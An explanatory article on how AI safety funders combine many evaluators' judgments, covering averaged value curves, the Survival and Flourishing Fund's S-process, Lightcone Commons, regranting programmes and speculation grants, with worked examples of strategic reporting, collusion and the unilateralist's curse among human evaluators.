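# Combining many evaluators' judgments to allocate research funding

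## Why funders pool judgments and what a pooling rule does

A research funder is the person or body whose money is being given out, such as a foundation, a government agency or a wealthy donor. Funders rarely judge proposals alone, because they receive more than any one person could assess, in more specialties than any one person knows. They ask other people, called evaluators, to score applications on a panel, vote, donate or, in a few schemes, place bets. An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns all these inputs into one division of the budget. The simplest rule averages scores. Others match small donations, pay for work only after it has succeeded, or use a market to price each project's prospects. Changing the rule can redirect most of the money even if every evaluator's judgment stays the same.

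One judge is not enough to evaluate grants in AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists national security, cybersecurity, machine learning and China among the subjects a grantmaker may need to know, and mentions that a single call for proposals can bring in 500 projects. Grantmakers therefore consult specialists, who often disagree. The grantmaker then has to decide whom to trust or how to combine their views, which amounts to using an unwritten aggregation rule.

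The operators of Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in 2026 on which several funders share evaluators, describe the difficulty more bluntly. They say that few signs reliably separate good grants from bad ones, and applicants can game most of those. Applicants have every reason to pitch hard, which makes evaluation adversarial. Many of the best grants are small, so an expert's time can cost a lot relative to the grant. They add that each funder would rather pay last, because if another funder covers a project they both like, the first has more money left for projects only it cares about.

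### More money than judges

Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, by 80,000 Hours' count. Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to give over $1 billion in 2026. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the field's funders, estimates that from 2025 to 2026 Longview Philanthropy's giving will rise from $60 million to $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation's from nothing to $250 million. Its rows add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. These are best guesses, and some money appears in more than one row. The Longview figure for 2026 is a half-year's growth multiplied by two.

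Much larger sums may follow, from people made rich by AI companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began trading publicly on November 19, 2026. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) updated a TechCrunch estimate to the share price of November 23 and put charitable commitments at about $144 billion. That total covers a company fund holding 5% of the shares, the shares employees have pledged, and the company's match on those pledges. It leaves out the seven cofounders' promise to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic's filing describes that promise as voluntary and revocable.

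Very little of this is money for AI safety yet. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that antipoverty and animal-welfare groups are preparing for a share of it, and that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until spring. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected in September that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Spending perhaps $400 billion in assets at 10% a year would produce such a figure, but Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, which gives those two inputs, describes both as highly uncertain. For AI safety alone, the model in *AI safety philanthropic capital* yields $6.84 billion a year, nearly four times the 2026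 total, though its author presents this as a scenario, not a forecast.

All of this depends on the share prices of a few AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter relayed an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the field's established donors also have much of their wealth tied to AI, in which case a crash would hit them and newer donors at the same time.

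The supply of people to judge proposals has not kept up. Dividing the bulletin's expected giving for 2026 by its staff counts gives about $14 million for each person working on AI safety at Coefficient, and $125 million for each of the two at the OpenAI Foundation. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money usually sits in an account for another year. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and the guide is a recruiting document, so one would expect it to stress the shortage, but the staff counts also suggest there is one. A funder in this position can hire more full-time grantmakers. It can also make more use of the part-time judgments of many people, but it then needs a rule for combining them.

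### From scores to curves

Research agencies commonly use a panel of reviewers who each score every proposal. The agency averages the scores, ranks the proposals, and funds them from the top of the list until the money runs out. Reviewers may disagree widely, which is a separate problem. Even with perfectly reliable reviewers, this method loses information because each score rates a whole proposal at the budget the applicant requested. A reviewer cannot record that the first $50,000 would do a great deal of good and the next $100,000 rather little.

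A marginal value function is a curve that gives the value of the next dollar to a project, given what the project already has. Suppose a funder has $150,000, three projects and three evaluators, X, Y and Z. For each project, each evaluator states the value of the first dollar and the amount of funding at which a further dollar would be worth nothing. The value falls in a straight line between those two points. The unit of value is arbitrary, but a 10 from X has to mean the same as a 10 from Z.

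| Evaluator | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, zero at $200,000 | nothing | 6, zero at $100,000 |
| Y | 8, zero at $200,000 | nothing | 9, zero at $180,000 |
| Z | 4, zero at $100,000 | 10, zero at $200,000 | 2, zero at $50,000 |

The funder averages the three curves for each project and then gives every dollar in turn to the project whose average is highest at that moment. X's value for A drops by 10/200, or 0.05, with each thousand dollars; Y's drops by 0.04 and Z's by 0.04. If a, b and c are the thousands of dollars that each project has so far, the averages are:

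- A: (10 + 8 + 4 − 0.13a) / 3, which starts at 7.33
- B: (0 + 0 + 10 − 0.05b) / 3, which starts at 3.33
- C: (6 + 9 + 2 − 0.15c) / 3, which starts at 5.67

(The formula for A holds up to $100,000 and the one for C up to $50,000, the points at which Z's lines reach zero. The answer stays inside both limits.)

A has the highest starting value, so it takes the first $38,500 or so by itself, until its average has come down to 5.67 and C becomes equally attractive. A and C then share the next $100,500, with A taking about $53,800 of it and C $46,700, and at that point both averages have sunk to 3.33, where B starts. About $11,000 remains. All three projects share it in such a way that their averages stay level, and B gets more than half because its averaged curve is the flattest. The money runs out with every average at about 3.23:

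- A: (22 − 3 × 3.226) / 0.13 ≈ 94.8, or about $95,000
- B: (10 − 3 × 3.226) / 0.05 ≈ 6.4, or about $6,000
- C: (17 − 3 × 3.226) / 0.15 ≈ 48.8, or about $49,000

No other division of the $150,000 has a higher total value on the averaged curves. If a panel had used the first-dollar figures as scores, it would have ranked the projects in the same order (A, C, B), but the grants would have depended on how much the applicants requested. If A's applicants had requested $150,000, A would have received the whole budget.

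The straight falling lines are a convenient simplification. If a project needs $80,000 before it can hire anybody, its curve stays at zero until that point and then jumps, and a funder who looks only at the next dollar will never reach the jump. The $6,000 for B may have this problem, since it is hard to do much research with that amount.

### Estimates and preferences

With sole control of the budget, Z would have given B about $133,000 and A the remaining $17,000, while X and Y would have given B nothing. Whether $6,000 is a sensible compromise depends on what the three were reporting.

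The evaluators may have been estimating a common fact. In that case, B has a true value per dollar that nobody knows, and each evaluator estimates it more or less accurately. Averaging is then justified because independent errors partly cancel. If each of n evaluators has a typical error of σ, and the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of σ/√n, which for three evaluators is about 58% of one person's. Errors that the evaluators share do not cancel. For the same reason, a better-informed evaluator deserves more weight, and one who knows nothing about the subject deserves none. Disagreement is also a sign that somebody is wrong, so it is worth having the evaluators talk and checking afterwards who was right.

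Alternatively, they may have been stating preferences: Z wants B to exist, and X and Y do not care whether it does. In that case nobody is wrong, more evidence need not bring them closer, and there is no true value for the average to approach. The weights then represent how much say each person should have, perhaps because of whose money it is or whom the work will affect. Giving Z a third of the say is a decision about fairness, so a record of accurate forecasts is irrelevant to it.

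Real reports mix predictions about what will happen with judgments about what matters. The funder bulletin describes Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, as concentrating within AI safety on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced systems, while Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, favors restrictions on AI such as off-switches and liability laws, along with some constructive work. They differ partly in their predictions and partly in their values, and neither donor could easily say how much each contributes. An aggregation rule still has to treat the resulting numbers as either predictions or values.

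In the example, this affects where much of the money goes. Suppose the numbers are estimates, and X and Y wrote "nothing" for B because they do not know the field. The funder should then leave out their zeros and use Z's curve alone as the estimate for B. The division becomes about $48,000 for A, $95,000 for B and $8,000 for C, even though no evaluator has changed an opinion.

### False reports, false names and pacts

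Z can get the same result without persuading anyone by claiming that B's first dollar is worth 30 instead of 10. The average for B then starts at 10, as it did when the funder ignored the two zeros, and B again receives $95,000. The value of the whole division, measured by Z's honest curves, nearly triples. Z's claim is a strategic report, meaning one that differs from what the evaluator believes or wants in order to move money in the evaluator's favor. Economists call a rule strategy-proof if no participant can gain by reporting falsely, and averaging curves is very far from strategy-proof.

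Z could also gain influence by signing up twice, even while judging every project honestly. Posing as several people to gain influence is called a Sybil attack. Adding a second, identical Z to the average raises B's grant from $6,000 to about $57,000. This is a serious risk if anyone with an email address can take part, but not much of one if the funder picks three evaluators by name.

Collusion involves several real people who coordinate their inputs to gain at the others' expense. If X and Y agree to double every figure they report, B receives nothing, while A and C receive about $98,000 and $52,000. X and Y are both better off by their own honest curves, and Z is worse off. The gain is small because X and Y were already getting most of what they wanted. Collusion between people who would otherwise have lost could shift far more money.

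A ceiling on the figures helps. If nobody may report a value above 10, Z can favor B most by reporting a 10 that never declines for B and zero for A and C, which brings B about $16,000. The ceiling does not affect the second Z, whose figures are all within it. It also prevents an honest evaluator from reporting that a project is worth 30, which is presumably the kind of project a funder hopes specialists will find.

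## The S-process: recommenders take turns spending a budget

In the averaging example, Z could move $89,000 to project B by writing down a larger number, because everyone's figures went into the same sum. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants mainly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, uses a procedure called the S-process (short for "Simulation Process"), in which inflating numbers this way has no effect. A computer simulation gives each evaluator, called a recommender, a share of the budget to spend on the projects they value most. The simulation uses a recommender's curves only to rank that recommender's own options, so nobody needs to know whether a 10 from X means the same as a 10 from Z.

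### How a round runs

Tallinn chooses the recommenders, partly at random, from people he thinks would do the job well. Twelve took part in 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Three chose to stay anonymous, and the others included Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Recommenders skim all the applications, declare conflicts of interest and decide which projects to investigate.

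For each project they evaluate, recommenders write a note and draw a marginal value function. In a 2021 round, which distributed $9.6 million, they drew it by setting three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which a further dollar would be worth nothing, and how much the line between those points bends. The project list also included an entry called "hold", for recommenders who would rather leave money for a later round than spend it on the remaining applicants.

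A recommender with a conflict of interest may answer questions about the applicant but may not fund it. This rule hurts the applicant less than it would on a panel, because any other recommender can still fund the applicant. In 2025, when MIRI's president was a recommender, MIRI received a recommendation of $1.607 million, of which $1.561 million came from a group of recommenders he was not in.

The recommenders then read each other's notes, argue in several long meetings and revise their curves. The simulation can run at any point, so they can see which disagreements would change the funding and spend their time on those. In one earlier round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommenders pick discussion topics by approval voting, in which each person votes for as many topics as they like. The figures become final at the end of the last meeting.

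Meanwhile, the funder draws a curve for each recommender, showing the value of letting that person direct the next dollar, given how much they have already directed. The funder can read the notes and follow the discussions before finalizing these curves. After the simulation produces its grants, the funder may adjust them and may also make grants that the process did not endorse.

### Who directs the next $1,000

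Descriptions of the simulation differ. Some have the recommenders taking turns, with each giving $1,000 to whichever project they value most at that moment. Others have the funder handing every $1,000 to the recommender whose curve is currently highest, who then passes it to their own top project. Turn-taking is what the funder's curves produce when they are all the same. Each $1,000 that X directs pushes X's value a little below Y's and Z's, so the next $1,000 goes to one of them, and then to the other. If the funder trusts X more, X simply gets more turns. Both descriptions fit one algorithm:

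```
directed[r] = 0 for every recommender r
received[p] = 0 for every project p

while the funder has money left:
    r = recommender with the highest funder_curve[r] at directed[r]
    p = project with the highest curve[r][p] at received[p]
    directed[r] = directed[r] + 1000
    received[p] = received[p] + 1000

recommend received[p] for every project p
```

The program counts "hold" as one of the projects. Each project's running total includes money from every recommender, so a project becomes less attractive to one recommender as others fund it, even if that recommender has not yet given it anything.

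If the recommenders in the $150,000 example keep the same three curves each and take equal turns, each directs $50,000. X gives everything to A, which starts at 10 on X's curve and falls to 7.5. X values C less throughout, at 6 to start and 3 once Y has put $50,000 into it. Y starts with C at 9 and A at 8. Y's spending lowers C to 6.5, but X's spending lowers A to 6 on Y's curve, so Y gives everything to C. Z gives everything to B, and each project ends up with $50,000.

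B, which has one enthusiast, gets about eight times what averaging gave it. By the averaged curves, this division is worth about 8% less than the best one. The differences are larger by the recommenders' own curves. Compared with averaging, X loses 30% and Y loses 23%, while Z's total doubles.

The funder can change this without anyone changing their opinion of the projects. Suppose the funder's curves for X and Y start at 10 and reach zero at $100,000, and the curve for Z starts at 5 and reaches zero at the same point. X and Y direct the first $100,000, and Z gets its first turn only after their curves fall to 5. Z takes half the turns over the last $50,000, because its curve falls half as fast as theirs. X and Y finish with $62,500 each and Z with $25,000, so B's grant is half what it was.

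### One enthusiast or the average

The fund designed the process to favor projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everybody mildly likes, and it warns readers in its announcements not to treat the grants as the group's average opinion. There is a good argument for this if most recommenders know little about most projects. If X gives B a zero out of ignorance, that zero would pull B down under averaging but does not hurt it here. However, the simulation treats X's zero the same way if X has spent a week on B and concluded that it is worthless. That finding can affect the result only if X persuades Z, or persuades the funder to trust Z less.

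The 2024 round added a partial counterweight, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) calls the Synthetic Mean Recommender. This simulated participant directs a share of the money like the human recommenders, using an average of their curves weighted to give each person equal influence. If it took every fourth turn in the example, using the averages from the previous section, it would give its entire $37,500 to A.

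| Rule | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | $95,000 | $6,000 | $49,000 |
| Equal turns | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Funder trusts Z half as much at the start | $62,500 | $25,000 | $62,500 |
| Equal turns plus a synthetic mean | $75,000 | $37,500 | $37,500 |

The real one has had less influence than that. It directed 9% of the recommended money in 2024 and 10% in 2025, somewhat more than the average human recommender. Its choices look different from theirs. In 2025 it gave $676,000 to FAR AI, a research organization, while all twelve people together gave $243,000. It also gave $431,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, compared with the humans' combined $325,000, and nothing to MIRI.

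### The 2024 and 2025 rounds

Both rounds had six recommenders in a Main Track, three in a Freedom Track and three in a Fairness Track. Applicants could flag their projects for the Freedom and Fairness tracks. Tallinn was the only funder.

| Money directed by | Recommenders | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $11.78 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $3.29 million | $13.99 million |
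| Fairness Track | 3 | $2.26 million | $1.80 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | simulated | $1.69 million | $3.58 million |
| Total recommended | | $19.01 million | $34.33 million |

Each total was well above the fund's advance estimate, which was $5 million to $15 million for 2024 and $10 million to $20 million for 2025. The estimates for individual tracks were less accurate. The fund had expected the 2025 Freedom Track to direct between $2 million and $4 million, but the track directed three and a half times the upper figure. On average, a Freedom recommender directed $4.7 million, a Main recommender $2.5 million and a Fairness recommender $0.6 million. The fund does not publish Tallinn's curves, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that gap reflects his trust in particular people and how much their readiness to spend.

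Recommenders in 2025 often funded applications outside their own track, so the track labels describe the recommenders better than the projects. Projects that applicants flagged as aimed at neither freedom nor fairness received $18.91 million, while those flagged for both received $10.71 million, those for fairness alone $3.6 million, and those for freedom alone $1.11 million.

Some of the 2025 money came as matching pledges, in which the funder promises to match outside donations to an organization, up to a limit and before a deadline. Each organization chose its own rate, from $0.25 to $4 of the funder's money per outside dollar. Choosing a pledge improved an applicant's standing because the algorithm also counted the effect of the outside donations. The lowest rate presumably helped most, since each of Tallinn's dollars would then bring in four others, but it also made the pledge much harder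 to collect. FAR AI chose a rate of 0.25 and had to raise about $2.9 million to receive its full $719,000. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose a rate of 3 and had to raise $90,000 to receive its full $270,000.

The fund lists 29 such pledges worth $8.83 million, in addition to $0.88 million in speculation grants (small early grants made before the round) that it later made conditional. To collect all 29 pledges in full, the organizations would have to raise about $15.4 million from other donors. The four that chose the lowest rate would have to raise $9.1 million of that. The fund hoped the pledges would encourage other donors and make its grantees less dependent on it. Whether they do depends on how much of the outside money the organizations would have raised anyway.

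### Lightcone Commons

For most of its history, the S-process had one main customer. Lightcone Infrastructure, which helped write its software, opened a version to other donors in the summer of 2026. Oliver Habryka's launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), invites anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year to join. Funders can choose evaluators to defer to, bring their own, or pick projects directly.

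Evaluators on the platform submit a funding order, the sequence in which they would spend money if they were the only funder. For example, an evaluator might fund project Alpha until another dollar there is no better than a dollar to Beta, then fund both until another dollar to either is no better than a dollar to Gamma, and so on. This works as well as numerical curves, because the simulation used a recommender's curves only to decide which of that person's options came next. Funders submit orders too, and can include evaluators in them alongside projects. Habryka advises evaluators to list much more spending than their likely budgets would cover, since others will partly fund popular projects.

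People who want to fund the same thing split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If a funder with $10 million and another with $5 million both want an evaluator to direct $3 million, they contribute $2 million and $1 million. If one party wants a project to have $100,000 and another wants it to have $150,000, they split the first $100,000 and the second party pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

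Splitting a project's funding in proportion to budgets can give a different result from taking turns. Suppose P and Q direct $50,000 each and both want a project to receive $50,000. P ranks it first, while Q would first give $25,000 to something else. If they take turns, P has already put $25,000 into the project by the time Q gets to it. They then split the remaining $25,000 equally, so P pays $37,500 in total and Q pays $12,500. If they instead split the full $50,000 in proportion to their budgets, each pays $25,000, and P is not penalized for ranking the project higher.

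Funders also negotiate at the end. Whenever one changes a budget or an order, the others may respond, and the round closes only when every funder has approved their final grants. If they keep responding to each other's changes without agreeing, Habryka says he will broker a compromise or, as a last resort, remove a funder. A funder who locks in an amount and has not paid within two months may never take part again.

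For the first round, Habryka expected grants totaling $15 million to $25 million. He tentatively listed $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others contributed as much. He also listed about $5 million from the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, at least $5 million from two anonymous donors, and about $2 million each from the Long Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund. Lightcone Commons has since decided the grants and published a report on the round.

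The new platform dropped several of the fund's rules. Evaluators need not attend meetings or look at every application, there are no tracks, and applicants can receive full consideration without a speculation grant. The software no longer boosts matching pledges automatically, so evaluators must decide whether a match makes a grant more worthwhile. A commenter who had taken a pledge from the fund approved of this change, arguing that many matched donations would have happened without the match.

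Another commenter, writing on the fund's behalf, disputed parts of the comparison and gave some details of the fund's 2026 practice. Recommenders can now admit an application that has no speculation grant, as long as it met the deadline and they evaluate it themselves. The fund had also added AI to the process in between five and ten ways that year. One was a tool that suggests improvements to recommenders' notes, using a checklist of seven features shared by the most useful past notes. Habryka had heard that the checklist was a compulsory rubric for judging proposals, and he removed that claim from his post.

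The platform does let funders share evaluators, who are in short supply. Habryka estimates that a donor needs two or three hours to finish a round with an evaluator they already trust, about 10 if they must first work out which evaluators to trust, and about 50 if they pick projects unaided. An evaluator needs at least 40 to 50 hours to start and another 20 to 30 each quarter. Every funder on the platform can use the same evaluator's work, so the total time saved grows as more funders join. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) calls the platform a strong implementation of an urgently needed idea. Mowshowitz has taken part in the fund's process four times, but he is also one of the platform's paid evaluators.

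### Waiting, swapping and pitching

Inflating figures has very little effect in the S-process. If Z claims that B's first dollar is worth 30 instead of 10, B still gets $50,000, because B was already Z's first choice. If X and Y double everything they report, nothing changes. The Synthetic Mean Recommender combines figures across people, but the fund's weighting for equal influence should correct for anyone who inflates all their figures.

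Recommenders gain more by understating the value of a project that someone else will pay for. Suppose P and Q have $50,000 each and share a favorite project, which is worth 10 per thousand dollars to both of them for its first $50,000 and nothing after that. Each also has a private favorite, worth 6 per thousand to its backer and nothing to the other. If both report honestly, they each put $25,000 into the shared project and $25,000 into their own, and each gets 500 + 150 = 650. If Q instead reports the shared project's value as 5 per thousand, all of Q's money goes to Q's private favorite and P pays for the shared project alone. Q then gets 800 and P gets 500. If both understate its value this way, the shared project receives nothing and they get 300 each.

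This is the same reluctance to pay first that makes funders hold back, now among their advisers. Discussion makes holding back easier, because Q needs to know that P will pay, and recommenders see each other's opinions for weeks before the figures become final. Splitting bills by budget does not remove the temptation, because Q can place the shared project so far down the funding order that Q's budget runs out before reaching it. On Lightcone Commons, every funder and evaluator can see these orders by default, which may shame some people out of doing this or show them how much they can get away with.

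Trading favors is less of a problem in the S-process than on a committee that votes, where two members can each support the other's weak project and both projects pass. If recommender X moves $10,000 from project A to project B in return for recommender Z moving $10,000 from B to A, both projects end up with the same funding as before. A swap gains something only when it gets around a restriction. For example, a recommender barred by a conflict of interest from funding an organization could ask a colleague to fund it in exchange for a similar favor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not limit how much recommenders and funders talk outside the process, so it relies on their honesty to prevent such swaps. Those who took part in the 2021 round seem to have cooperated in good faith.

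Recommenders also have reason to compete for the funder's trust, because more trust gets them more turns. On Lightcone Commons it also gets them more pay, because evaluators receive 2% of the grants made on their recommendation. If evaluators directed all of a $20 million round, they would share $400,000. The fee rewards them for explaining their reasoning well enough that funders defer to them, which is presumably its purpose. But they earn nothing for advising a funder to keep the money, which may be the best advice in some rounds. In 2021 the recommenders apparently saw too few good projects for any of them to have spent the full budget alone, but together they spent nearly all of it because each found different projects worth funding.

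The process also gives applicants an incentive to ask for more money. Suppose a recommender values the first dollar to a project at 10, thinks the project could use up to $120,000, and has other options worth 5 per dollar. If the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $120,000, the project gets funding until that value reaches 5, at $60,000. If the applicant can make a case for using $240,000, the line falls half as fast and the grant doubles to $120,000, even though the recommender likes the project no better. Recommenders could bend the line to correct for this, but in 2021 the correction was clumsy, and the fund's developers planned to let them draw any falling curve.

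An applicant also needs only one strong supporter, so it may benefit from writing for one reader. It is not very hard to guess who that reader might be. Mowshowitz, Irene Solaiman and Nell Watson were recommenders in both 2024 and 2025, and Habryka named seven of his platform's evaluators when he opened it to applications. Most of these people have published a great deal about what they think matters. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply* (2026), evaluators may also publish their funding orders, including how far each project's recommendation was filled, and later applicants can study these. Tailoring is harmless if it gives a specialist the specialist version of a plan, but it is more worrying if the applicant has worked out what one recommender is credulous about, because the other eleven cannot vote against the grant.

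### The unilateralist's curse

The problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action alone. If the action is harmful but hard to judge, it happens whenever the most optimistic person mistakes it for a good one, which is more likely in a larger group.

Suppose recommenders estimate a harmful project's value with independent, normally distributed errors, and its true value is one standard deviation of those errors below zero. If each recommender funds the project when their own estimate is above zero, a single recommender would fund it by mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.84³, or about 40%, with three recommenders and 87% with twelve. If the twelve instead funded it only when the average of their estimates was above zero, the chance would be about 0.03%.

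These figures exaggerate the danger in a real round, because a project has to beat a recommender's other options, not just look better than nothing, and recommenders who have talked for weeks do not make independent errors. For most grants the curse hardly matters, since a useless project wastes only its own budget. It matters for projects that could hurt people outside the process, such as research that makes a dangerous technology easier to build or a campaign that turns officials against a whole field. Requiring a second supporter would reduce the risk, but in the same model the chance that at least two of the twelve make the mistake is still 59%, and the requirement would also have excluded project B.

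Recommenders can publicly disendorse a grant, and the fund marks that grant with one asterisk for a single objector or two for more than one. In 2024, the Charter Cities Institute had two asterisks beside its $119,000 recommendation, all of it from the Freedom Track. In 2025, Ovelle Bio had two beside $667,000, and Zig Zag Technology had one beside $30,000. The marked grants made up 0.6% of the recommended money in 2024 and 2% in 2025, so either serious objections are rare or recommenders seldom make them public.

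Other donors can see from an asterisk that someone who studied the project thought it should not get the money. The asterisk may also protect the objector's reputation, although the announcements give neither names nor reasons. The project still gets its grant, and averaging did little to prevent funding in Ovelle Bio's case, where the Synthetic Mean Recommender contributed $108,000 despite the two objections. If curves cannot go below zero, a recommender who thinks a project is dangerous lowers its average no more than one who thinks it is pointless.

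In the S-process, only the funder can stop such a grant, by removing it in the final adjustments. A disendorsement gives him a reason to reconsider it. Lightcone Commons deliberately lets no participant block what another pays for. Habryka wants people with clashing worldviews to share costs where they agree. If one funder covers a project's full cost, it can go ahead even if it alarms every other funder on the platform.

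## Delegated grant budgets that grow with good results

A funder can use many people's judgment without combining it by giving each person a budget to grant independently, which is called regranting. The regrantors don't have to draw curves or persuade each other, and their separate decisions determine how the money is divided. The funder only has to choose the regrantors and the size of each budget. Some funders later resize the budgets so that people whose grants turn out well control more money.

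If X, Y and Z from the earlier example each receive $50,000 to grant and cannot see each other's grants, A gets about $67,000, B $50,000 and C $33,000. With equal turns in the S-process, each project got $50,000. The difference arises because Y puts about $17,000 into A without knowing that X has already given it $50,000. That money would have done more good at C, according to Y's curve. Regranting therefore works best if regrantors know about different projects or publish their grants quickly.

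The main argument for delegating grant budgets is that one person eventually runs out of good ideas. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Manifund is a funding platform that was raising money for its own AI safety regranting program at the time.

### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund (2022), financed by the people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began a regranting trial in February 2022 with 21 people, whose names it did not publish. By April it had more than 100 regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. It set aside over $100 million for six months. By mid-June the regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. More than half of the regrantors had made none, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more.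 Eleven grants of $500,000 or more made up $23 million of the total, and the 110 grants under $50,000 came to $2 million.

Staff screened each grant for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. They paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund itself later supported the projects the regrantors had started, so a regrantor could earn more by guessing what the staff would like.

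The Future Fund itself made the only broad assessment of the trial, after less than four months. It preferred regranting to its other methods. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as an open call for applications, and most of the grants went to projects the staff would not otherwise have known about. The staff would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. The fund offered this figure as evidence that regrantors were not wasting money. The figure also suggests that regrantors contributed more by finding projects than by judging them, since their judgment was decisive for only about a fifth of the money.

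FTX collapsed in November 2022, before the fund had published the fuller review it planned. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) passed on secondhand reports that groups of friends had performed for regrantors, and at least one story, also secondhand, of a regrantor funding people they found attractive. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, replied that the biggest errors were probably grants that nobody made. He also doubted that keeping the regrantors' names private had worked.

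### Manifund's regrants

Manifund publishes its regrantors' names and often their reasons. By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million in total, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The average grant was about $15,000. Manifund regards these as the best:

| Recipient | Regrants | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, which studies how structure forms in neural networks during training | $143,000 in 2023 | Merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving |
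| Rob Long, who researches AI consciousness | $7,200 in 2023 | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million |
| Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom, who build tools for studying models' inner workings | $27,500 in 2023 | DeepMind and Anthropic use Neuronpedia's tools |
| WMDP, a test of models' hazardous knowledge | $190,000 in 2024 | Became the standard test for research on removing such knowledge |
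| ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast | $38,000 in 2023–24 | Grew from part-time work to five full-time staff |
| Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming | $335,000 in 2023 | Grew from eight people to about 40 |

Manifund's staff chose this list after asking Claude to rank all the past regrants, and kept six of Claude's top eight. They treat the Timaeus grant like an early stake in a startup and calculate that its value has grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million, more than their total regranting budget to date. That figure is based on how much a later funder, Coefficient, was willing to pay, so it is too high if Coefficient overvalued the research.

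*Reviewing AI safety regranting*, an earlier review by Manifund employee Richardson, focused more on the work itself. Richardson credited Timaeus with publishing numerous papers and showing that its research agenda was worth pursuing, but conceded that other funders would probably have funded Timaeus anyway, some months later. Richardson also liked a $9,000 regrant for a 2024 overview of AI safety research. The overview drew about half as many upvotes as the 2023 edition, and a planned version for policymakers never appeared. Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors who funded the overview, thought less of the grant than Richardson did.

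As Manifund argues, a few successes can justify a whole program if a few grants produce most of the value. But the staff picked these six out of 201 projects after seeing how they turned out, so the list cannot show whether regrantors choose better than anyone else would have.

The regrantors' choices are also less independent than the structure suggests. Evan Hubinger, who had mentored one of Timaeus's founders, was the first to fund Timaeus, and Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* reports that two of the other three backers followed because of his endorsement. In the 2025 cycle, the eight largest projects received $1.1 million of the $2 million that regrantors gave, and seven of the eight had funding from more than one regrantor. Manifund also recruited many of that year's regrantors from its past grantees, which brings in people it knows to be good but may keep the money within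 the same social circle.

### Speculation grants

Manifund's staff give more money to regrantors whose grants impress them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a formula instead. It has about 40 "speculators", who can recommend grants at any time of year from budgets that average about $500,000. Together they control about $20 million, up from $4 million when the program started. Tallinn supplies the money, and the speculators never receive any of it.

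These grants are advances on the next S-process round. If a project receives $50,000 from a speculator and is then recommended for $200,000 in the round, it gets the remaining $150,000. If it is recommended for only $30,000, it keeps the $50,000 but gets nothing more. A speculation grant also guarantees that the recommenders will consider the application. According to SFF's count, reported in the *ai safety funder bulletin*, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. The speculators therefore also do much of the screening.

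SFF records each grant as an "impact future", an entry that later raises the speculator's budget by an amount that depends on what the recommenders think of the grant. A special run of the simulation values the grant in "first dollars", a scale on which the most valuable dollar granted in the round counts as $1 and every other dollar counts as less. Tallinn chooses a total amount for refilling the budgets, called the settlement budget, and the formula divides it in proportion to those values:

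```
multiplier = settlement budget / sum of all grants' first-dollar values
settlement = grant's first-dollar value × multiplier
new budget = old budget − grant + settlement
```

In SFF's example, a speculator called Alice has $200,000 and gives $50,000 to the Beta Institute. That grant is worth 33,000 first dollars according to the recommenders' curves. Tallinn's settlement budget is three times the total first-dollar value of all the grants, so Alice's grant settles at 3 × $33,000 = $99,000. Her new budget is $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

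At a multiplier of three, a speculator breaks even if the recommenders value the grant at a third of a first dollar per dollar spent. The multiplier also depends on how the recommenders value everyone else's grants. Suppose they valued the only other grant in Alice's round at 17,000 first dollars, bringing the total to 50,000, and the settlement budget was $150,000. If they had valued the other grant at 50,000 instead, the multiplier would have fallen to about 1.8 and Alice would have finished with about $210,000, even though their opinion of her grant was the same.

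### Predicting the next panel

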